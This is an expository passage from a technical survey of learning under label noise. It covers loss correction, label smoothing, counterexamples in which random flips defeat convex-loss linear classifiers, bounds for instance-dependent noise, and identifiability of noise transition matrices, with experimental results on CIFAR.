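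Forward correction works better in practice than backward correction. Patrini and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 after replacing 60% of the labels in five of the classes with the label of a similar class. Accuracy was 54% with uncorrected cross-entropy, 74% with backward correction and 88% with forward correction, against 90% with the original labels. Cats and dogs were swapped in both directions at that rate, so J for the pair was −0.2, but knowing T made even these misleading labels usable. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, the accuracies were 17%, 37% and 68%, the last of which is about what the network achieved without added noise. Each figure comes from a single run.

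Backward correction can lower accuracy when there is little bias to remove. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 83% accuracy, compared with 87% for uncorrected cross-entropy. Because both methods are optimal with infinite data, Patrini and colleagues suspect numerical problems in inverting T or the effect of the altered loss on optimisation. They suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which makes the gradient steps more stable but leaves some bias.

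They also argue that label noise doesn't change the curvature of the loss in networks built from ReLUs, units that output the larger of zero and their input. The curvature with respect to the scores is indeed the same for every label, because p − ỹ changes with the scores only through p. To extend this to the parameters, they treat the scores as piecewise linear in all the weights together. But the scores are piecewise linear only in the weights of one layer at a time, so in a deep network the result covers only the curvature within each layer.

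All these figures use the true T. When T was estimated from the noisy data, the accuracy of forward correction fell from 88% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 16% on CIFAR-100.

### Label smoothing has the same expected gradient

Label smoothing is a common training technique that replaces each label vector ỹ with (1 − λ)ỹ + λu for some small λ. If the labels are correct, the expected gradient is

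∇z(x) ((1 − λ)(p − η) + λ(p − u)),

which is the formula for symmetric noise with λ = 1 − s. Smoothing with λ = 0.1 over ten classes pulls on the model exactly as hard, on average, as 9% of wrong labels.

Label smoothing and label noise differ in variance. Smoothing gives every cat the same target, 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class, while noise gives most cats a target of 1 for "cat" and a few a target of 0. A model trained on smoothed correct labels therefore has no individual errors to memorise.

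Smoothing labels that are already noisy strengthens the pull. With ε = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the target for a class that is certain to be correct falls from 0.6 to 0.55. If smoothing helps a network trained on wrong labels, it must do so through something other than the expected gradient, perhaps by limiting how closely the network fits each label.

Removing the bias of symmetric noise requires negative label smoothing. With ε = 0.4 and ten classes, backward correction replaces the one-hot label with 1.72 for the observed class and −0.08 for each of the others, which is smoothing with λ = −0.8. Hu and Ma list negative label smoothing among the techniques that reduce the fitting of wrong labels.

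### What an infinite population leaves out

The formulas so far average over an unlimited supply of labelled examples, in which similar cat pictures keep appearing with newly drawn labels. If 60% of those labels are right, the best a model can do is give "cat" a probability of 0.6. A training set usually contains each picture once, with one label that stays the same in every pass. The expected gradient describes the first pass well, when each batch is new to the model. In later passes, the model can lower its training loss further by memorising each picture's label, right or wrong.

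In experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, the accuracy of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% with correct labels to 70% at a noise rate of 40%, 52% at 60% and 33% at 80%. The population formulas, by contrast, predict that with ten classes a perfectly fitted cross-entropy model picks the right class at any symmetric noise rate below 90%. MAE fell to 48% at a noise rate of 80%, even though its expected gradient always points the right way. At that rate s is only 0.11, so the useful part of the gradient is about a ninth of its clean size, but the random part has not shrunk with it.

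The calculation also assumes that the model can represent the noisy posterior. A linear classifier usually cannot, so even symmetric noise can change which class it predicts.

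## Counterexamples: when random flips ruin a simple classifier

Symmetric noise pulls the best prediction at every input towards uniform guessing, but a model that can set its prediction at each input separately still chooses the same classes as before. A linear classifier has less freedom. With two classes it computes one score, s(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features, and the same weights w serve every input. Its probability for class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and its expected gradient on the observed labels is

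average over x of (p(x) − η̃(x)) x.

Gradient descent stops when this average is zero, even if the individual terms are not. A prediction that is too low at one input can balance one that is too high at another. Noise changes the targets η̃, and therefore the terms that must balance, which can leave the predictions for some inputs on the wrong side of ½.

### Four points in the plane

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows that randomly flipped labels can make any boosting algorithm that minimises a convex potential fail. Boosting algorithms combine many simple rules into a weighted vote, usually by minimising such a potential. A convex potential is a loss of the form φ(s) for label 1 and φ(−s) for label 0, where φ is smooth, convex and never increasing, slopes downwards at s = 0 and approaches 0 as s grows. Examples are the logistic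 loss log(1 + e^(−s)), which is the two-class cross-entropy, and e^(−s), the loss behind AdaBoost.

The data set has four points, two of which coincide. All four have the true label 1, and γ is a small positive number.

| Role | Position | Position for γ = 0.05 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | (0.05, 0.25) | 1 |
| Penalisers | (γ, −γ) | (0.05, −0.05) | 2 |

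The weight vector (1, 0) gives every point a positive score, so it classifies all of them correctly. Any vector that points between 11° below the horizontal axis and 45° above it does too. With correct labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss drives the loss towards zero and learns to classify all four points correctly.

When each label flips with probability 0.1, the target at every point becomes 0.9, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2. Pushing a point's score beyond that raises its expected loss. With a horizontal vector (w₁, 0), the large-margin point has score w₁ and the other three have only 0.05w₁. Raising those three to 2.2 would require w₁ = 44, which would give the large-margin point an expected loss of about 4.4 because its label is sometimes wrong. Among horizontal vectors, w₁ = 3.04 minimizes the total expected loss, and it gives the other three points a probability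 of 0.54.

Increasing the second weight, w₂, raises the combined score of the small points without affecting the large-margin point. Each unit of w₂ adds 0.25 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.05 from each penaliser's. The expected loss therefore falls as w₂ grows from zero, and reaches its minimum at w = (2.92, 3.54).

| Point | Probability of class 1, best horizontal vector | Expected loss | Probability of class 1, minimiser | Expected loss |
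|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | 0.954 | 0.351 | 0.949 | 0.345 |
| Puller | 0.538 | 0.635 | 0.737 | 0.408 |
| Each penaliser | 0.538 | 0.635 | 0.492 | 0.706 |
| Average over the four | | 0.564 | | 0.541 |

The minimiser of the logistic loss points 50° above the horizontal axis, 5° beyond the range of directions that classify all four points correctly. It gives the two penalisers a score of −0.03, so it gets half of the points wrong, no better than chance. Minimising the number of errors would have given a correct classifier, since the horizontal vector disagrees with 10% of the observed labels and the minimiser with 50%. But the minimiser has the lower logistic loss.

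The proof for other convex potentials rests on the slope of the expected loss at a single point,

Z(s) = (1 − ε) φ′(s) − ε φ′(−s).

At s = 0 the slope Z is negative, so raising the score lowers the expected loss. As s grows, φ′(s) goes to zero while −φ′(−s) stays at least as large as −φ′(0), so Z eventually turns positive. For every convex potential, then, there is a finite score beyond which raising the score further increases the expected loss. Long and Servedio look for a minimiser of the form (α, (1 + γ)α), just above 45°, where the penalisers score −γ²α. They show by continuity that some γ below 1/6 makes both components of the gradient zero there. Because the expected loss is convex in w, that point is a global minimum.

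Stopping training early does not always help. If the points are rotated so that the minimiser lies on a coordinate axis, a booster that adjusts one weight at a time reaches it in its first step. Long and Servedio also ran boosters on 100 larger data sets of the same design, each with 4,000 examples, 21 two-valued features and 10% flips. A majority vote of the features matches every label before the flips, but the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss.

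### A loss that never saturates

The theorem does not apply to a convex loss if Z never turns positive. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed the two-class form of the unhinged loss, which is 1 − s for label 1 and 1 + s for label 0. It is negatively unbounded, so it keeps falling past zero as a correct score grows. With 10% flips, its expected value at a point of class 1 is 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1(1 + s) = 1 − 0.8s. As s grows, the decrease in loss from the correct labels always outweighs the increase from the wrong ones.

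For every score, the loss values for the two labels add up to 2, so the loss is symmetric, and symmetric noise only rescales its expected gradient. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that it is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and added constants. This is because if two convex functions add up to a constant, each is also concave, and only straight lines are both convex and concave. Lemire Paquin and colleagues extend the result to K classes, for losses that treat all classes alike and never increase as the score of the labelled class rises.

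Because the unhinged loss is a straight line, it has a minimiser only if the length of w is limited. That minimiser points in the direction of the average input, with inputs of class 0 counted negatively. For the four points above, the average is proportional to (1.15, 0.15), a direction 7° above the horizontal that classifies all four correctly. Flips multiply the average by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. In experiments on points of this design, van Rooyen and colleagues drew 800 training examples at a time and compared the unhinged loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s) for label 1, which is the standard loss of support vector machines. The hinge loss had an average error of 21% with 20% flips and 42% with 40% flips, while the unhinged loss made no errors at either rate.

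Strong ℓ2 regularisation, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, gives other convex losses nearly the same protection. A large λ keeps all scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line. The hinge and unhinged minimisers are identical when λ is at least the squared length of the longest input. For other convex potentials with a second derivative, the minimiser's direction approaches that of the unhinged minimiser as λ grows. On the four points with 10% flips, λ = 0.01 turns the logistic minimiser from 50° to 27° and λ = 0.1 turns it to 11°, so both settings classify all the points correctly.

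### Immune to noise but wrong without it

This immunity only guarantees that flips don't make the classifier worse than the one the loss would have learned from correct labels. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a data set on which the unhinged loss fails even with correct labels. Again every point belongs to class 1. A quarter of the weight is on (1, 0), a quarter on (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half on (γ, −2γ). The vector (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly. For γ = 0.05 the average input is (0.288, 0.200), and the score of the third point is 0.05 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.200 = −0.006, so half of the distribution is misclassified. The same happens for every γ below 0.09.

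The linearity that protects the unhinged loss against noise also causes this failure. Increasing a point's margin lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the point is already classified correctly, so the two distant points outweigh the third. Strong ℓ2 regularisation leads to the same direction and therefore the same error.

Milder versions of both effects appear in natural data. On one benchmark in the experiments of van Rooyen and colleagues, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% both with correct labels and with 20% flips. The error of the hinge loss rose from 5% with correct labels to 21% with the flips. On the other three benchmarks in their main text, the unhinged loss matched the hinge loss without noise and had a lower average error with 20% flips. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss gives reasonable accuracy on natural data.

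### Loss or model class

The four-point example depends on a very restricted model, whose score has no constant term. As van Rooyen and colleagues point out, a constant makes the example trivial, because a score of 2.2 everywhere gives every point its target of 0.9. But adding a point −x of class 0 for each point x of class 1 brings the failure back. The constants b and −b then give the same expected loss, so by convexity the best constant is zero, and the minimiser for w is the same as before.

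Richer models avoid this failure more completely. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, wrote a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model with the same losses, and ran it on Long and Servedio's data. Linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy within a few steps once γ was small enough. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers reached the noisy posterior, and therefore the right class, with every loss tested. The reason trees succeed applies beyond this dataset. Symmetric flips leave the share of 1s in each leaf on the same side of ½, and each leaf has its own prediction to match that share. This test is easy, though, because all the points have the same true label, so a tree with no splits already classifies them correctly.

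The conference version, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attributes the failure to linear separators, not to the losses or the algorithms. The earlier version warned against blaming the model alone, which fits the evidence better. On the four points, minimising either the unhinged loss or the number of errors selects a correct linear classifier. The logistic loss can also succeed, given a richer model. The failure requires both a loss that penalises confidence on flipped labels and a model that cannot lower its confidence at one point without affecting the others. Long and Servedio's original paper makes much the same point, explaining that an unrestricted model can give every error the same loss by being equally unsure everywhere.

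Random flips can also ruin classifiers trained with non-convex losses. Van Rooyen and colleagues minimised two such losses designed to resist noise, TangentBoost and t-logistic regression, on the four points with γ = 1/60 and 30% flips. Both resulting classifiers misclassified the penalisers.

### How far the theorem reaches

By the theorem, for every convex potential and every flip rate there is a separable data set on which the linear minimiser is no better than guessing. The data set is chosen after the loss and the flip rate, so γ may depend on both. With the logistic loss and γ fixed at 0.05, the minimiser misclassifies the penalisers only when the flip rate is above about 7.4%. With 1% flips, it misclassifies them only when γ is below about 0.0085, which puts the large-margin point more than 80 times as far from the origin as the penalisers. Low noise is therefore harmful only if a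 few inputs lie much farther out than the rest, in a direction that gives the others only small margins.

Some common distributions have no such imbalance. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, study two bell-shaped clusters of equal size and shape, one per class, with random flips. The linear minimiser of the expected logistic loss is then a multiple of the best weight vector, so flips change the model's confidence but not its decisions. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves a similar result for a single bell-shaped cloud of inputs that a line divides into two classes. There, any weight on a direction unrelated to the label only adds random spread to the scores, which a convex loss penalises. The four points lack this symmetry because w₂ helps one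 of them and hurts two others.

The theorem also concerns the minimiser of one fixed loss, and other algorithms can learn the same data. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) uses a sequence of convex losses, each reweighting the points according to the current classifier to imitate the count of errors. Its algorithm reaches an error rate at most a small amount δ above the bound on the flip rate. When all labels flip at the same rate ε, an error of ε + δ on the observed labels means a true error of δ/(1 − 2ε), which can be made as small as desired.

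*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) keeps a linear vote but minimises the worst-case error over all distributions that resemble the training data. Like the unhinged loss, the method maximises the average score in favour of the observed labels, but it caps the score of every input so that no single point can dominate the average. Its guarantee covers any pattern of wrong labels, including deliberate ones. The extra error the guarantee allows grows with the share of wrong labels and with the distance between the weights learned with and without noise, so the guarantee is weak when those weights are far apart.

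For neural networks, the theorem applies directly to a linear layer trained on fixed features, such as the outputs of a pretrained network. When training adjusts every layer, the features change too, and a network flexible enough to produce any score at each point can reach the target of 0.9 everywhere. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that with an unrestricted model, symmetric flips leave the chosen classes unchanged for every loss whose minimiser picks the more probable class. That result assumes unlimited data, and a more flexible model needs more examples. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether equally stark failures exist for other widely used combinations of loss, algorithm and model.

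## What can be learned when errors depend on the input

The classifiers in the previous section failed because one set of weights had to fit every input. A model that can fit each input separately avoids this failure, and under symmetric noise it learns the right classes. When errors depend on the input, even such a model can learn wrong classes from unlimited data, and no method can rule this out without further assumptions.

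### Where most labels are wrong, the gradient reverses

Suppose an input certainly belongs to class 1, but its label is wrong with probability r. An untrained model gives class 1 a probability of p = ½. The slope of its loss with respect to the score difference is p − 1 = −½ with correct labels and averages p − (1 − r) = r − ½ with observed labels. The noisy slope is therefore 1 − 2r times the clean one, so it shrinks to zero as r rises to one half and changes sign beyond that. At r = 0.6 the noisy slope is +0.1, so training pushes the model away from the correct class from the first step, and p settles at 0.4. More examples only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.4.

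Symmetric noise also reverses the gradient, but only once the model is more confident than the observed labels justify. By then the correct class already has the highest probability.

The first section described a set of 300 pictures in which all 30 wrong labels fall on 50 blurry animals. Annotators called 20 of the 25 blurry cats "dog" and 10 of the 25 blurry dogs "cat". A perfect learner sees unlimited pictures of the same kind and matches the noisy posterior at every input. It calls the blurry cats "dog" because 80% of their labels are "dog", and the blurry dogs "dog" because 60% of theirs are. It therefore gets 25 of the 300 pictures wrong, all of them blurry cats.

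The damage doubles if the 30 errors are split equally between the blurry cats and the blurry dogs. With 15 wrong labels each, the majority label is wrong in both groups, and the perfect learner misclassifies all 50 pictures.

| Where the 30 wrong labels fall | Wrong labels | Error of a perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of all cats and all dogs | 10% | 0% |
| 80% of blurry cats, 40% of blurry dogs | 10% | 8.3% |
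| 60% of blurry cats, 60% of blurry dogs | 10% | 16.7% |

This amplification is limited. If the true class of an input is certain, the perfect learner gets that input wrong only when some wrong label is at least as common as the correct one, which means its labels are wrong at least half the time. The share of inputs the learner gets wrong is therefore at most twice the share of wrong labels, or 20% here.

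### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, measure how much the observed labels reveal about the right answer at each input. With two classes, their relative signal strength is

M(x) = max{ (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 }.

The denominator is the probability of the more probable class under clean labels minus that of the other class, and the numerator is the same difference under observed labels. Where the observed labels favour the other class, the ratio is negative and the strength is set to zero. Substituting η̃ = a + Jη turns the ratio into J + (a − b)/(2η − 1). If both error rates equal r, this is 1 − 2r, the factor by which the gradient shrank above. The ratio is 1 − 2b for an input that certainly belongs to class 1 and 1 − 2a for one that certainly belongs to class 0. With dog as class 1, the blurry dogs in the second row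 of the table have a strength of 0.2 and the blurry cats have a strength of zero.

The strength can also exceed 1. If an input has η = 0.6 and every annotator gives it label 1, the strength is 0.5/0.1 = 5, because the labels favour the better answer more clearly than correct labels would.

With K classes, the definition compares the leading class with every other class j and keeps the smallest ratio:

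M(x) = min over j of (max_i η̃_i − η̃_j) / (max_i η_i − η_j),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. Suppose an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and its observed labels have probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The second class leads the first by 0.3 and the third by 0.5, where correct labels would give a lead of 1 over both. The strength is 0.3, set by the closest rival. If the observed label were always the third class, the strength would be 0.

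A noisy posterior can be further from the clean posterior than another and still have a stronger signal. For a clean posterior of (0.05, 0.7, 0.25), the noisy posterior (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) swaps the probabilities of the two less likely classes, while (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) changes each probability only slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is 0.32 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The first still has slightly higher signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67, because a classifier only needs to identify the most likely class.

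### What no method can guarantee

A method's excess error is its error rate on true labels minus that of the clean Bayes classifier. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues consider all problems in which at most a share ω of the inputs has a strength of κ or less. They prove that for any method trained only on n noisily labelled examples, some problem in this collection gives an expected excess error of at least

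((K − 1)/K) ω + (a constant) × (1/κ) √(1/n).

They also bound the error of the simplest possible method, which ignores the noise and picks, from some family of classifiers, the one that disagrees with the fewest observed labels. If the family contains the noisy Bayes classifier, the expected excess error is at most

ω + (a constant and logarithmic factors) × (1/κ) √(V/n),

where V measures how flexible the family is.

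In both bounds, the first term is the error from inputs whose observed labels carry little or no signal, and it does not change with the number of examples. The second is the usual error of learning from a finite sample, divided by κ because a weak signal makes the right class harder to identify.

The proof of the lower bound uses a problem that no method can reliably solve. One input has weight ω, its observed label is always class 1, and its true class could be any of the K. The training data look the same in all K cases, so any answer is wrong in K − 1 of them, and a method's worst-case error is at least its average error over the K cases. At several other inputs, the observed labels favour one of two classes by a margin of about 1/√n, which is too small for n examples to settle reliably. The margin for true labels is 1/κ times as large, so each wrong choice increases the error on true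 labels by 1/κ times as much as the error on observed labels.

The upper bound follows from the definition of strength. At inputs where the strength exceeds κ, choosing the wrong class adds at most 1/κ times as much excess error on true labels as on observed ones. The remaining inputs have total probability ω, so they add at most ω. Any classifier's excess error on true labels is therefore at most ω plus 1/κ times its excess error on observed labels, which standard learning theory bounds.

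The bounds on the ω term differ because a learner that knew which inputs had a weak signal could guess at random on them and be right one time in K. With two classes, following the observed majority on those inputs can be twice as bad as guessing. For ω = 1/6 and three classes (the last row of the table), no method can guarantee a long-run excess error below 11.1%, while ignoring the noise guarantees at most 16.7%.

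The upper and lower bounds on the second term scale the same way with n and κ, but their constants are very different. With two classes, V = 11, κ = ½ and a million examples, the explicit version of the upper bound is 0.30. The explicit lower bound is about 0.000002 when the best classifier disagrees with at most a quarter of the observed labels. Constants in such proofs are rarely tight, but bounds this far apart don't rule out another method that needs far fewer examples.

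A second theorem covers inputs with a weak but nonzero signal, which a learner can eventually get right. It assumes that the share of inputs with signal strength at most κ is at most ω + C·κ^α. The permanent error is then at most ω, which can be as small as the share of inputs where the noisy and clean Bayes classifiers disagree. The rest of the bound shrinks as n^(−α/(2+2α)), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 1 this is n^(−1/4), so halving that part takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

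### When ignoring the noise does no harm

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied two-class noise whose rate r(x) varies with the input but not with the true class. Setting a = b = r(x) in the formula for the noisy posterior gives

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2r(x)) (η(x) − ½).

If r(x) is below one half everywhere, the two sides have the same sign, so the noisy Bayes classifier equals the clean one. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error on true labels is at most its excess error on observed labels divided by 1 − 2r_max, where r_max is the highest rate of wrong labels at any input. If r_max is 40%, the excess error on true labels can be up to five times the excess error on observed labels, but it still goes to zero as the classifier approaches the best one for the observed labels. The result does not cover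 the blurry pictures, because their 60% rate of wrong labels for both animals is above one half.

This guarantee applies to models that can represent any classifier. For a symmetric loss, the expected gradient at x is 1 − 2r(x) times the gradient with the correct label, so training on the observed labels is like training on correct labels with less weight on the noisier inputs. The weights don't matter if the model can fit each input separately. A linear classifier has to trade off errors on some inputs against errors on others, and may misclassify those with less weight.

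The guarantee also depends on the cut-off being ½. For any other cut-off t, Menon and colleagues show that η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + r(x)(1 − 2t). Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever the probability of disease is above 0.1. The equivalent cut-off on η̃(x) is 0.14 for X-rays with a 5% error rate and 0.34 for those with a 30% error rate. No single cut-off on the noisy posterior therefore works for all X-rays, and the right one for each is unknown unless r(x) is known.

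Ranking inputs by how likely they are to be in class 1 is less sensitive to label noise. Menon and colleagues prove that η̃ keeps the order of η under a broad form of boundary-consistent noise, in which errors become more frequent as η approaches ½. The two error rates may differ, subject to a condition on their difference. Under this noise, a ranking learned from the observed labels stays correct even if the threshold for dividing it into classes is unknown.

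Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues give exact conditions for the noisy and clean Bayes classifiers to agree when there are K classes. When every input has a certain true class, they agree if and only if the correct label is the most common one at every input. If η may take any value, they are guaranteed to agree only when the noise at each input is symmetric, with a rate that may vary between inputs but stays below (K − 1)/K. With two classes, this is the condition of Menon and colleagues, which is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. In a test on handwritten digits with symmetric noise, a small network reached 91% accuracy with 80% of labels wrong, 85% with 85% wrong, and 9% with 90% wrong.

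### Anchor points and identifiability

Correcting for noise requires an estimate of the transition matrix T. When T is the same for every input, anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain, can supply one. The noisy posterior at an anchor point is a row of T. If pictures like a clear photograph of a cat are labelled "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, the cat row is (0.8, 0.2, 0). One anchor point per class gives the whole matrix, and inverting η̃ = Tᵀη then gives the clean posterior η at every other input. In the scattered set of the first section, with a = 0.2 and J = 0.7, a picture of a cat or dog that is labelled "dog" 55% of the time has a clean probability of (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.5 of being a dog.

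The anchor points don't have to be known in advance. With two classes and J > 0, η̃ = a + Jη has its minimum, a, where η = 0 and its maximum, 1 − b, where η = 1. In practice these extremes come from an imperfect model of the observed labels. Patrini and colleagues adapted this kind of estimate to many classes, but forward correction was much less accurate when it used their estimates.

When T(x) varies with x, an anchor point reveals only one row of the matrix, at that input. The noisy labels at x are then compatible with any clean posterior. If every row of T(x) equals η̃(x), the equation η̃_j = Σ_i T_ij η_i holds for every η, because the η_i add up to 1. A fixed matrix cannot have rows equal to η̃(x) at every input, since η̃ differs between inputs.

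Requiring J(x) > 0 everywhere doesn't solve the problem, as Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show with three inputs. One certainly belongs to class 0 and one to class 1, so both are anchor points. The third is ambiguous, and two situations produce the same observed labels for it:

| | Clean probability of class 1 | Errors | Probability of an observed 1 |
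|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 0.625 | 20% of true 1s become 0 | 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Situation B | 0.375 | 20% of true 0s become 1 | 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5 |

J is 0.8 in both situations, and the labels at the anchor points are the same, so no amount of data can distinguish situation A from situation B. The best answer is 1 in A and 0 in B, and a wrong guess raises the error at that input by 0.25.

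Im and Grigas use this construction to bound the error of any method from below. If a(x) + b(x) is at most ρ, with ρ below 1, the expected excess error is at least ρ/16 in the worst case, even if anchor points exist and few inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Ignoring the noise gives an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes with more data, so they too conclude that doing so is optimal up to a constant factor.

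Their bounds depend on the amount of noise, while relative signal strength depends on which inputs it affects. Under 20% random classification noise, ρ is 0.4 and the upper bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. The relative signal strength there is 0.6 at every input, so ω = 0 and the permanent error is zero. Relative signal strength also applies to the blurry pictures, where a + b is 1.2 and the condition ρ < 1 fails.

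Collecting several labels for the same input can help. With two classes there are three unknowns at each input: η(x), a(x) and b(x). One label per input gives one number, the probability of an observed 1, and two labels give two, the probability that both are 1 and the probability that exactly one is. Three labels give three numbers, which are enough to solve for the unknowns if the annotators err independently given the true class. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) prove that identifying T(x) generally takes several noisy labels per input, and *InstanT* (2023) restates the proof that three are enough and two are not.

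The solution also requires both classes to be possible at the input. If the true class is certain, repeated labels reveal nothing more. Even with a thousand annotators, a blurry cat that 80% of them call a dog gets the same split of votes as a blurry dog that 20% of them call a cat.

### Assumptions that narrow T(x) down

Methods for instance-dependent noise must rule out some of these competing explanations, and they differ in the assumptions or extra data they use to do so.

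Im and Grigas describe a model with bounded rates, in which a(x) and b(x) never exceed known limits. These limits can show which true class is more likely at some inputs. If η(x) is at most ½, then η̃(x) = a + Jη is at most ½ + (a − b)/2. So if at most 30% of true 0s become 1 at any input, class 1 must be the more likely true class wherever the observed label is 1 more than 65% of the time. With the same limit on b, class 0 must be more likely wherever the observed label is 1 less than 35% of the time. Between 35% and 65%, the observed labels do not determine which class is more likely. Their method combines labels consistent with the Bayes classifier with others that human experts have checked.

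Other assumptions make it possible to use some inputs to estimate T(x) for others. In part-dependent noise, each part of a picture, such as an animal's ears or fur, contributes its own pattern of errors, so each picture's matrix is a combination of a few shared ones. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar inputs have similar matrices, because people tend to make the same mistakes on pictures that look alike. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) separates the part of the input affected by a hidden source of errors from the rest. Each estimate is only as good as the assumed structure. For instance, if most labels on blurry pictures are wrong, assuming that similar pictures have similar matrices will not reveal it.

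Confidence scores add information that no number of further labels could provide. In the model of Berthon and colleagues, each example comes with the probability that its label is correct. If a blurry cat is labelled "dog" with a confidence of 0.2, the learner can infer that the label is probably wrong. The scores must be accurate on the inputs where annotators are unreliable.

Menon and colleagues assume instance-only noise, meaning that the error rate at an input is the same for both classes. *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) uses this assumption to correct the loss with one estimated value per input instead of a matrix. With a = b = r(x), backward correction replaces the label ỹ with (ỹ − r)/(1 − 2r), and the expected gradient equals the clean one at every input. An unrestricted classifier with a cut-off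 of ½ doesn't need this correction, but the correction helps when the model is restricted, the probabilities need to be calibrated or the cut-off is different. Aydın and colleagues tested the method on images, audio and tabular data, with neural networks and boosted decision trees.

The assumption rules out errors that mostly go in one direction, such as missed diagnoses on blurry X-rays. It also leaves error rates above one half undetectable, because a rate r with clean probability η gives the same distribution of observed labels as a rate 1 − r with clean probability 1 − η. For example, blurry pictures with a 60% error rate cannot be distinguished from pictures of the opposite animals with a 40% error rate.

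Zhu, Zhang and Ren use a second data set with checked labels. For example, a hospital may have many X-rays whose labels a program extracted from health records, plus a few that radiologists have checked. The method estimates η̃(x) from the large set, and a(x) and b(x) by comparing the two labels on the checked X-rays. It then moves the cut-off at each input from ½ to (1 + a(x) − b(x))/2. Suppose that for blurry X-rays a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, because the program often misses pneumonia, so the cut-off is 0.3. A blurry X-ray with η̃(x) = 0.4 then gets the new label "pneumonia", which is the more likely true label because its clean probability is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75.

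When η̃(x) lies within a safety margin of the cut-off, the method either asks experts for the label or draws a random one in each pass through the data, using the estimated clean probability. Under class-conditional noise, the method only has to estimate two error rates from the checked examples, and the squared error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of checked examples. When the rates vary with x, it has to estimate two functions from the same few examples. This is easier than learning the diagnosis directly only if the errors depend on x in a simpler way than the disease does. The method also assumes that J(x) > 0 at every input.

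### What "nearly optimal" means

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues call ignoring the noise nearly minimax optimal. A method is minimax optimal over a collection of problems if no other method has a smaller worst-case error, meaning the largest expected error on any problem in the collection. Because the result compares only worst cases, another method can still do better on many or most of the problems.

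For example, class-conditional noise with unequal error rates shifts the cut-off. Inputs between the correct cut-off and the shifted one have a strength of zero, and a learner that ignores the noise misclassifies all of them, however much data it has. Someone who knows that T is fixed, and has anchor points to estimate it, can move the cut-off back and remove the error. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the collection also contains problems with the same observed labels in which the observed majority is right and moving the cut-off would be a mistake. The extra assumption helps because it excludes those problems, but it can hurt if it is false.

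The theorem also covers only the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels, chosen from a family of limited flexibility. A deep network trained end to end with cross-entropy satisfies neither condition, and Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the noise when training one often performs much worse than specialised methods. They therefore freeze a pretrained network, use its outputs as features, and train only a linear classifier on the noisy labels, choosing the strength of its ℓ2 penalty by cross-validation on the same labels.

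They tested this on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the CIFAR photographs labelled by human annotators. The table gives percentage accuracy on correct labels. In the "worst" label set of CIFAR-10N, 40% of labels are wrong. ProMix, a specialised method for noisy labels, had the best published results on both datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 96.3 | 73.8 |
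| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 95.7 | 83.2 |
| Linear classifier on features from a network trained on ImageNet | 85.3 | 62.9 |
| Linear classifier on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR pictures | 87.8 | 58.0 |
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 38.4 | 16.6 |

DINOv2 is a large network trained on images without labels. With its features, the linear classifier beat the best published result on CIFAR-100N by nine points and also led on the four cleaner sets of CIFAR-10N labels. With either of the other pretrained networks, it did much worse than ProMix. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the quality of the features, so the comparison does not show that ignoring the noise works better than correcting for it.

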